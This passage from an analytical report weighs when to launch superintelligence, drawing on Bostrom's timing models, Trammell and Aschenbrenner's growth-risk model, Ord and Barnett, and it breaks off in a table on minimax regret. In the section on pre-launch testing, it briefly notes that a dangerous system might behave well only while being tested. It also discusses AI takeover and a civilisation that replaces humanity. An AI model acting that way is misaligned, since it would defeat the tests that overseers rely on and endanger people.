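The best wait depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is zero if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, because waiting then achieves too little. It is 9.4 years at 10 per cent, 3.9 years at 50 per cent and 1.7 years at 90 per cent, since faster work is finished sooner. The threshold above which waiting is worthwhile falls from 69 per cent at the slowest of these speeds to 1 per cent at the fastest. (For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per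 cent a year, the published table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.) If safety never improves, the only options in the model are again to launch now or never, and at a 95 per cent risk it is best to launch immediately, a result that Haggstrom singles out. Nobody has measured how fast the risk of catastrophe falls, so the formula cannot give a real launch date.

Several readers complained that Bostrom assumes the 1,400-year life expectancy instead of showing that superintelligence would make it possible. One argued that if he had assumed a million years, nearly every entry in his tables would have been an immediate launch. Bostrom conceded that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI risk is high. He added that his later models, which include discounting, do not always produce an immediate launch, even if people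 live for a billion years.

In the first timing model, if people who survived the launch never died, the threshold would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent, and a starting risk of 50 per cent would still justify waiting nine years. A ten-year lag between the launch and the new medicine also makes little difference, because the lag would be the same whatever the launch date.

A much smaller medical gain does change the answer. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 6.4 per cent and the best wait starting from a 50 per cent risk would be 19.5 years. The result therefore depends on whether superintelligence would stop ageing or only cure some diseases, which is an assumption of the model.

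### The same calculation for one person

Bostrom's 40 years is a worldwide average. The table below applies his threshold to people with different amounts of time left, again with safety improving by 10 per cent a year. The figures were calculated for this report, using his assumption that each person's yearly chance of dying stays constant until the launch.

| Years left | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
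|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 32% | none | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 48% | none | 4 months |

The 40-year-old woman in the earlier example should wait nine years if the risk today is 50 per cent. Her 20-year-old daughter, with 60 years left, should want to wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent. Her elderly mother, with ten years left, should want to launch almost immediately, when the risk of killing all three of them is still nearly 50 per cent.

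Assuming a constant hazard makes everyone look too impatient, because the chance of dying is actually low for decades and then climbs. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has much less than a one-in-forty chance of dying this year. The threshold formula still holds if m0 is the hazard at the time of the decision. Healthy people in their early twenties already have the low hazard that a successful launch would give everyone, so their threshold is zero for now and they gain nothing by hurrying until they are older. An elderly woman who can expect to live another ten years might have a 5 per cent chance of dying this year, which makes her threshold 32 per cent instead of 48.

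The same correction applies to the world as a whole. Bostrom's model has 2.5 per cent of people dying each year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of a population of roughly 8 billion. At that rate, launching now is best only if the starting risk is below about 6 per cent, not 19, so a starting risk of 10 per cent would justify waiting a few years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. At 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 8 per cent, and the best wait from a 50 per cent risk is about 17 years. These thresholds and waiting times are also this report's calculations. The surgery comparison still holds, but the patient can wait longer than the model implies.

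### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. He discounts future years at 3 per cent, makes life after the launch twice as good, and gives additional years of life less value the more of them a person has. The waits in the table come from his paper. The other two columns are calculated here from his formulas, and all rows use his original death rate and safety progress of 10 per cent a year.

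| Assumptions | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch after that wait | Cutoff for now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| And life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| And diminishing value of life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

Discounting changes the now-or-never choice most. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the person's remaining years, rather than 35 times as much, and the cutoff for acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Discounting has less effect on the best time to launch, because waiting also postpones the longer life.

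A better life after the launch makes people more impatient to launch, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the threshold in the discounted model would not exceed 34 per cent, because people would still have reason to improve their odds of reaching it. A large improvement in life also reverses the effect of discounting. A 3 per cent discount rate lowers the threshold from 19 to 15 per cent if life is no better after the launch, but raises it from 19 to 34 per cent if life is infinitely better, because people who discount the future don't want to wait for something so good. The threshold also depends on the real death rate. If 1 per cent of people die each year instead of 2.5 per cent, the threshold in the third row falls from 25 to 17 per cent.

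To model diminishing value, Bostrom applies Jones's utility function, without the constant ū, to the discounted, quality-adjusted years a person can expect. He sets γ at 0.26, based on health-economics studies of how people trade length of life against risk. Without discounting, a woman with this γ and 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between death and 80 years but accept one between death and 103 years. Readers who would refuse the second coin flip are more cautious than the model assumes, and their cutoffs are lower than those in the last row. The studies concern ordinary lifespans, so they provide little evidence of how much a person would value her eighth century. Bostrom also tried a function in which caution rises with the length of life at stake. It gave similar results in most cases, but much more cautious ones when the discount rate was low and the improvement in quality was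 large.

### Pausing at the last moment

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to improve in a burst once a system is ready, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its abilities to help. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his model, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months after superintelligence becomes possible, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier pace, and then very slow progress.

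The threshold formula shows why this favours a short, late pause. In an example calculated for this report, the risk is 50 per cent when the system is ready and falls at a rate of 90 per cent a year for the next six months. At that rate the threshold is 1 per cent, so people should keep waiting. After six months the risk is 16 per cent. If progress then slows to 10 per cent a year, the threshold rises to 19 per cent, and people should stop waiting because the risk is already below it. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

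If people could also control how quickly superintelligence arrives, it would often be best to speed up the earlier stage and reach the burst sooner. In one case, the system would normally take five years to arrive, but the best time to launch it is after 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on developers stopping once the system is ready, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

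Tests can further improve the timing of the launch. In another of his models, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, with an average of 50. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 per cent and a failure raises it to 64 (calculated here using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence). The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. This works only if dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. A dangerous system that behaved well only during tests would pass, and developers would launch it sooner.

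### Anti-ageing medicine without superintelligence

Waiting is harmful in these models because people die in the meantime, so anything else that kept them alive would make it much less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then postpone the launch by 50 years with the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. In the simple timing model, cutting the hazard from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent lowers the threshold from 19 to under 2 per cent and, when the risk starts at 50 per cent, lengthens the best wait from 9 to 32 years (calculated here).

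The effect is smaller for impatient people. If medicine alone gave everyone a 1,400-year life expectancy, people who discount the future at 3 per cent and expect life after the launch to be twice as good would still launch at a risk of about 11 per cent. They would do so to get the better life sooner rather than to avoid death.

Bostrom's critics on the forum asked why he treats anti-ageing medicine as a side case. One pointed out that he models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates how likely an anti-ageing breakthrough is over the next 20 to 40 years, although he admits that it could postpone the best launch date considerably. In his main tables he therefore assumes no such breakthrough. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that it has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees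 as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He also thinks that if the death rate changes dramatically around the time superintelligence becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than to fall. Weaker AI might help people make new bioweapons, for example, whereas many new medicines would first need long clinical trials. If the death rate doubled, the threshold would rise from 19 to 32 per cent.

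Other readers suggested preserving the brains of people who die, so that a later superintelligence might revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone has signed up. If everybody did, and each had a 50 per cent chance of revival after a successful launch, the effective death rate would halve and the threshold would fall to about 10 per cent.

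### Conflicts between groups

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. The old and sick have less time to wait, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. With a 3 per cent discount rate and the 40-year average lifespan, someone whose life would become twice as good should prefer a launch when the risk is 25 per cent. Someone whose life would become ten times as good should prefer a launch when it is 32 per cent (calculated here).

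Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but according to Bostrom this only narrows the gap in average remaining years and doesn't close it. Poor people therefore have another reason to favour speed, besides the one in Jones's model, where they value extra consumption more.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, a position called prioritarianism. Suppose that half of a population has 60 years left and the other half has ten. If everyone counts equally, launching now is best at any risk below 35 per cent. If the people with ten years left count double, the threshold rises to 40 per cent (calculated here).

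This assumes that having few years left makes a person worse off. Bostrom rejects the alternative view that the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives the two equal claims. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and much older people have already lived longer, so this comparison also favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, where many infants die, he finds the answer unclear.

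On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little to a life. This view changes the answer more than any other in his discussion. If a 40-year-old woman is sure to reach 70, and later years count for nothing, she has no reason to accept any risk for a longer life. If superintelligence would make her life twice as good, she should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, compared with 98.6 per cent in Bostrom's model. The old have little to lose from a launch, but the young could lose the years that count most, so on this view giving priority to the worse off favours delay.

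Bostrom replies that people who hold the view are probably thinking of old age as it is today, with its illness, loneliness and loss of independence. Youthful health and friends who also live on would remove those problems. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and people answering on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. This is good evidence that life does not lose its value at 70. But the patients were thinking about a single year, and someone who wants to live to 90 may still not want to risk the lives of 20-year-olds for a chance of living to 900.

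Most people also care about the lives of their relatives. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out, but they do not in the family from the earlier table. If the 40-year-old woman gives equal weight to her own life, her mother's and her daughter's, her best wait, starting from a 50 per cent risk, falls from 9.4 to about 6 years (calculated here). Her mother's life affects the date most because her mother's yearly chance of dying is six times her daughter's. A woman with several children and no living parents would want to wait longer than the average person.

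### A lottery that kills 97 per cent

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A forum commenter pointed out that, in the now-or-never model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the plan horrific, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the plan leaves survivors who can have children.

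Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out how the benefits are distributed. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. Another possible difference he gave is that the lottery leads to very unequal results even if everyone has the same chance, and some people regard such inequality as bad in itself.

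The first difference is weaker than it looks, because a company that launched a system with a known high chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to advance. The second is hard to accept because it counts the survival of 3 per cent of humanity as a drawback. His point about life expectancy is sound, but it defends the model by limiting what the model can show. The commenter added that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. For example, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent.

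### What people want besides more years

Forum readers objected that the models leave out reasons unrelated to life expectancy. People also want their children to be happy and humanity to survive, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is partly offset by concern for parents, and that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive matters, but said it belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

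One critic went further and called the person-affecting stance an indefensible basis for public decisions. The critic argued that, by the same calculation, any earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a 4 per cent chance of 1,400-year lives, and if it had lost, nobody alive today would have been born. Bostrom said he would not endorse the stance as a complete view, only as one consideration among several. He thinks governments come closer to it than to equal concern for everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. The critic replied that giving later generations less weight is very different from giving them none, and pointed to nuclear waste storage rules, which are meant to hold for hundreds of years.

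Even a modest concern for later generations changes the models' results substantially. Another reader suggested asking what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. In the basic timing model, with a starting extinction risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, purely self-interested people would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 per cent. If they accepted 819 expected years instead of 910, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 per cent (calculated here).

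## Future generations and the danger of standing still

On the impersonal view, nearly everything at stake belongs to people who do not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) roughly estimated how many there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the stars. If simulated minds ran on computers built around the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

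Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed urgent. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades. If a settled universe lasted a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of its value, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

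This result holds only if the discount rate is close to zero. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a one-point cut in risk justifies a delay of only a year or two (calculated here), because each year of delay takes 1 per cent off the value of everything that follows. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out any risk during the delay itself. If humanity ran a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction in every year of waiting, ten years of delay would cancel the one-point cut.

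Bostrom reaches a different answer in the same paper on the person-affecting view. He notes that any important policy changes which children people conceive, so hardly anyone in the distant future will be better or worse off because of it, since different people will exist instead. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each life in progress, a loss he put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But some people alive today might live to enjoy a settled universe if medicine stopped ageing in time, and he thought it unwise to put the chance below 1 per cent. These people need humanity to survive and the medicine to arrive before they die, so they have a reason to want faster progress. Bostrom works this out in detail in his 2026 timing models.

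### The time spent in danger

Putting safety first does not settle whether to go slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care only about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. They begin with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, so

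total risk = the sum, over all levels, of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−total risk).

At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a dangerous stage that lasts a century carries a total risk of 9.5 per cent, the same as in the earlier nuclear example. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to 4.9 per cent.

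Faster progress may still look reckless at the time. If the next stage carries a risk of 0.3 per cent a year, triple the current risk, people who hurry will face that higher risk sooner. But they would have had to go through that stage anyway, and they will also leave it sooner.

In this model, a general acceleration never lowers humanity's chance of surviving for ever. If the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the total risk over all years to be finite, acceleration reduces that total. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the original pace, and a temporary acceleration can't prevent it, though a permanent one might. Where catastrophe is certain even with acceleration, speeding up can still do harm because it may happen sooner.

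Permanent stagnation would keep the yearly risk of catastrophe at its present level, so catastrophe would eventually become certain. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting the 10,000 years that H.F. imagined. Returning to an earlier, safer level of technology would help only briefly if growth then resumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924, after which people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

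The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who must keep climbing because he will tire and fall if he stays still. MacAskill worries that growth might end when people can already make weapons such as engineered pathogens but cannot yet defend against them. The comparison is persuasive only if there is a level of technology at which the danger declines.

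The size of the present danger also matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their annual risk of 0.1 per cent from the economist Nicholas Stern, who assumed it in his work on climate change. At a tenth of that rate, a stagnant humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts are a much smaller threat, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that their chance of causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The danger of stagnation therefore comes from things people have already built, above all weapons, and disarmament would reduce it without any new technology.

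### Whether richer societies buy more safety

So far nothing in the argument explains why later technology should be less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that people will pay more for safety as they get richer. In their second model

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on measures such as pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing things. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, while halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. If a society doubled its technology and kept its consumption unchanged, x would halve, and the overall risk would therefore fall by half.

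A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, aiming for the most welfare over time. As in Jones's model, people have more to lose and less use for extra consumption as they get richer. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first, while the risk rises with technology, and later gives up more and more consumption to bring it down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after economic models in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. The result holds even if the planner cares little about distant generations. She starts spending on safety sooner if she expects faster growth, because she has a better future to lose.

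In their simulation, growth is 2 per cent a year, gamma is 1.5 and the risk today is about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years, to a little under 0.2 per cent, and then declines. In the long run the yearly risk takes more than 170 years to halve, so most of the danger comes after the peak. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

The risk falls fast enough for humanity to survive only if gamma is above 1. Utility then has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while the value of extra consumption keeps falling, and spending on safety eventually does more good than consuming more. With log utility, the yearly risk falls too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain. In Jones's model, a high gamma makes people refuse to gamble on AI, but here it gives them their only chance of a long future. Even with a high gamma, slow growth may not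 reduce the risk fast enough. With the simulation's values, if growth gradually slowed instead of continuing at a constant percentage, technology would still have to rise more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubled.

The argument is weakest where it relies on a sensible planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time rather than with wealth. The yearly risk is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, humanity has a 13.5 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. (The two powers were chosen for this report to illustrate their result.) In the second case, faster technological growth makes eventual catastrophe certain because safety does not keep up. This resembles the strain that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

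Rivalry between countries could also prevent greater wealth from making the world safer. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however much their citizens consume. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were both rich enough to spend more on safety, but neither could have achieved it alone. Growiec and Prettner add that in a world run by AI, the AI may underestimate the risk and fail to spend on safety if developers lock in its values before anyone realises that growth is increasing the danger.

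The model has also changed under criticism. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, alone. In that version, even a short stagnation could greatly shorten humanity's future, but catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy. *Summary*, Harris's (2023) digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, includes his objection that new technology, not consumption, plausibly drives the worst risks. The 2024 version ties risk to technology, but it still has to assume that safety spending can outpace the danger, which requires β to be larger than α. Otherwise, humanity can survive only by giving up nearly all its consumption.

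### Risks that haste does not reduce

Transition risk, by contrast, does not depend directly on how long progress takes. Suppose that progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 9.6 per cent whether the experiments take ten years or a hundred. If scientists hurry and make each experiment twice as dangerous, the total rises to 18 per cent. If they never run the experiments, it is zero. If transition risk were the only kind of risk, complete stagnation would be the safest course, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge.

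The effect of speed on the total danger depends on how much it raises the yearly danger. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same, because the danger lasts half as long. If the yearly danger more than doubles, the total rises. Safety policy can make speed less harmful. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a brief acceleration generally lowers even transition risk when gamma is 2 or less and society is already spending on safety. But they warn that this result exaggerates the savings from doing dangerous things at the same time. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory at once, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

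A revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage from it quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the safest rate may be finite if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Growth of 30 per cent a year could then be too fast, but any state risk at all keeps the safest rate above zero.

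Some readers have drawn a simpler and stronger lesson from the paper than it supports. 2PM, a business newsletter, concludes that people cannot remove risk by waiting and have to outrun it. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, please!, suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But the paper's main result concerns an acceleration of all technology together, including vaccines and other defences, and a pause in frontier AI would slow only one field. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth reduces risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) list building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of transition risk, to which the simple argument for speed does not apply.

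If a one-off risk of extinction is added to their simulation, the largest risk worth taking for AI depends heavily on the alternative. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 points, so a 1.1 per cent risk of extinction during the leap would cancel the gain. A leap of a century, as in the forecasts of Amodei and of MacAskill and Moorhouse, would raise the chance from 65 to roughly 75 per cent, and a one-off risk of about 14 per cent would cancel that gain. If AI removed all later danger, it would be worth a risk of up to 35 per cent. All these figures except the 0.7 points are this report's calculations. The limits apply when the alternative is ordinary growth with good safety policy. If the alternative is permanent stagnation, which makes survival impossible, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking.

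### Choosing a date for the gamble

A simple model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 weighs state risk against transition risk to find the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Humanity faces a background risk of extinction of λ a year until it launches a superintelligent system. A successful launch ends the background risk, and a failed one kills everyone. If the risk of a failed launch at time t is p(t), the chance of a good outcome is

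e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting helps as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing, in percentage terms, faster than λ. The best date comes when the two rates are equal. If safety work reduces p at a constant rate r, this happens when

p* = λ / (λ + r)

This is Bostrom's threshold for one person's life expectancy with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of the person's yearly risk of death, and no danger after a successful launch. The change makes an enormous difference. With safety improving by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's threshold is 18.6 per cent. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold for humanity is a little under 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait grows from 9 years to about 38. Humanity then has a 95 per cent chance of coming through, compared with 50 per cent if it launches now. (The waits and survival chances for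 humanity are calculated here.)

Most people alive now would lose some of their expected years of life in exchange for that improvement. At current death rates, well over a quarter of them would die during a 38-year wait. Someone who holds the person-affecting view could reasonably object to this trade, while someone who counts all future people equally would think the loss small compared with the improvement.

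Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should bring the risk close to zero before launch. The model supports this position if the background risk is low and safety work keeps succeeding, but not if progress stalls. When safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold rises to 9 per cent. If the launch risk stops falling altogether, launching immediately is the best choice in the model at almost any level of danger, as it is in Bostrom's. This last result assumes that the background risk never falls. If growing wealth or weaker AI reduced it, humanity could refuse a very dangerous launch and still have a future.

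Governments may use a higher λ than humanity as a whole, because a government may fear defeat or nuclear attack as well as human extinction. If it puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent, it will accept a launch risk of up to about 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for humanity. Safety research can then backfire. If a published technique lowers the risk of a launch from 15 to 8 per cent, a government that would have waited now launches, although humanity would be better off if it waited for more progress.

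### Reaching the end sooner

Faster progress has another possible downside, even if nobody launches anything too early. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a burst of progress that moves everything one year ahead, including technology, morals and institutions. Economists usually count this as a lasting gain, because life in every later year is better than it would have been. Ord points out that humanity will end at some point, so the value of the burst depends on whether it also brings that end a year sooner.

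Suppose a year of humanity's life is worth 1 today and will be worth 10 at the end. If humanity ends at a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, getting a year ahead means skipping a year worth 1 and gaining one worth 10, a net gain of 9. If humanity instead destroys itself with a technology that it reaches a year earlier, it skips the year worth 1 and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

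With these values, advancing progress is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the end date is fixed. Ord thinks this reasoning is a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but he doesn't claim the case is secure. He also notes that the historical evidence that progress improves people's lives doesn't settle the question, because it cannot show whether progress brings the end closer.

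State risk fits neither of his two main cases. If humanity moves through dangerous technologies faster, it spends one year fewer in danger and is more likely to reach a safe period. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a 65 per cent chance of survival, skipping one dangerous year raises that chance by about 0.07 percentage points. If the safe period would last a million years, this adds about 650 years on average, far more than the one year lost (this report's calculation). Whether progress is good for later generations therefore depends less on how good life becomes than on whether the worst dangers come from staying at one level of technology or from reaching the next.

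Ord's argument supports selective progress rather than stagnation. He says progress may be better than stasis even if it eventually causes humanity's end, because people who stand still never reach the better years. But if medical defences and better institutions reduce the danger and new weapons increase it, people can advance the defences and institutions and delay the weapons. Whether it is good to skip the early years of progress also depends on people's values. One reader thought it was, because the suffering from factory farming outweighs all the good in human lives and progress will eventually end factory farming. Ord agreed that this could be right, though most advocates of progress would not accept the premise.

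In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives a general method for such comparisons. He plots the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve and measures an action by the area it adds or removes under that curve. A one-year advance shifts the curve one year earlier, whereas preventing extinction saves all the area after the point where the curve would have ended. This explains why Bostrom could treat delay as a minor loss.

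### If AI outlives humanity

Bostrom's argument assumes that human extinction would leave the universe empty. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that this is true if an asteroid kills everyone but probably not if AI does. AI systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably outlive it, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle other galaxies. Barnett argues that this "catastrophe of replacement" would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive but would not destroy the potential of intelligent life that started on Earth. He would therefore weigh those 8 billion lives against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

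Barnett says that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay for one point would not. Bostrom's 2003 view was that one point was worth a delay of ten million years. Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, although at the current rate of 62 million deaths a year the total would be closer to 620 million. If AI could have prevented all of those deaths, a year of delay would lose as many lives as would be expected from 0.8 points of extinction risk. If it could have prevented half, the figure is 0.4 points. Both of Barnett's examples are far from these break-even levels, so they don't settle the harder cases.

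Denkenberger, a commenter on the forum, objected that the long-term stakes disappear only if a universe under AI control is worth almost exactly as much as one under human control. Even a difference of one part in a billion, Denkenberger argued, would outweigh everything that happens to people alive today. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, so the gain would be a brief extra period of human control rather than billions of years. Denkenberger replied that even a 1 per cent chance of keeping control permanently would make the stakes astronomical.

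On expected value, Denkenberger has the stronger argument in this exchange. If a ten-year delay lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point, the effect has a 1 per cent chance of lasting, and an AI civilisation would be worth 10 per cent less than a human one, the delay saves an expected hundred-thousandth of the future's value. Over a billion years, that is equivalent to 10,000 years, a thousand times the length of the delay (this report's calculation). But this result depends on the assumption that a human civilisation would be better. If AI civilisations were equally likely to be better or worse by the same amount, the expected gain would be zero. Some people expect AI minds to have richer lives than ours, while others doubt that they would be conscious at all. Barnett thinks that sophisticated AI systems would matter morally and that biology is not special in this respect.

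A successor civilisation is not guaranteed either. Toby Tremlett pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can look after themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the machines would stop. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, guessed at a 50 per cent chance that AI minds would be too unlike ours to build a civilisation, perhaps existing only in short bursts. Either outcome would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's original sense.

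Barnett's broader objection is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. People don't choose housing policies or wars by their effects that far ahead, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. This weakens the case for delay, but it weakens the survival argument for speed just as much, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner also rely on what happens centuries from now. That leaves the effects on people alive today, and Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, doubted that even these are as predictable as Barnett assumes. New drugs take many years to reach patients even after researchers know what to aim at, and many people ignore the health advice they already have.

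Barnett also doubts that a pause would make AI safer. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and he thinks recent improvements in language models follow the same pattern. The commenter titotal agrees that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but says this is harder when change is very fast, so the argument seems to favour gradual progress over acceleration. Learning from failures also requires surviving them. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one killed at most a few hundred people. They can learn from smaller AI failures in the same way, provided that those failures reveal the faults that could kill everyone.

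## Choosing by regret instead of expected value

Nearly every calculation so far needs a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. People who distrust such numbers can ask instead which choice they would regret least. That question has a personal version and a mathematical one, which have little in common besides the name.

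The best-known personal version is Jeff Bezos's. In 1994 he was a 30-year-old vice-president at a Wall Street firm, deciding whether to leave and sell books on the internet. In an interview reposted in Value Investing World's *Amazon.com's Jeff Bezos interviews* (2008), he says he imagined looking back at 80 and wanted to have as few regrets as possible, an approach he called a "regret minimization framework". He knew he would not regret trying and failing, but thought never having tried would haunt him. According to Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos*, he told his first investors they had a 70 per cent chance of losing all their money.

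The mathematical version is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951. It has nothing to do with feelings. Regret here means a shortfall:

regret = (best outcome any option would give in this situation) − (outcome of the chosen option)

A person lists the possible situations, finds each option's largest regret across them, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. She doesn't have to judge how likely any situation is.

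### The rule in years of life

The table uses Bostrom's averages of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. Regrets are in brackets.

| | AI would succeed | AI would kill everyone | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1,400 years (0) | 0 years (40) | 40 |
| Stand still | 40 years (1,360) | 40 years (0) | 1,360 |

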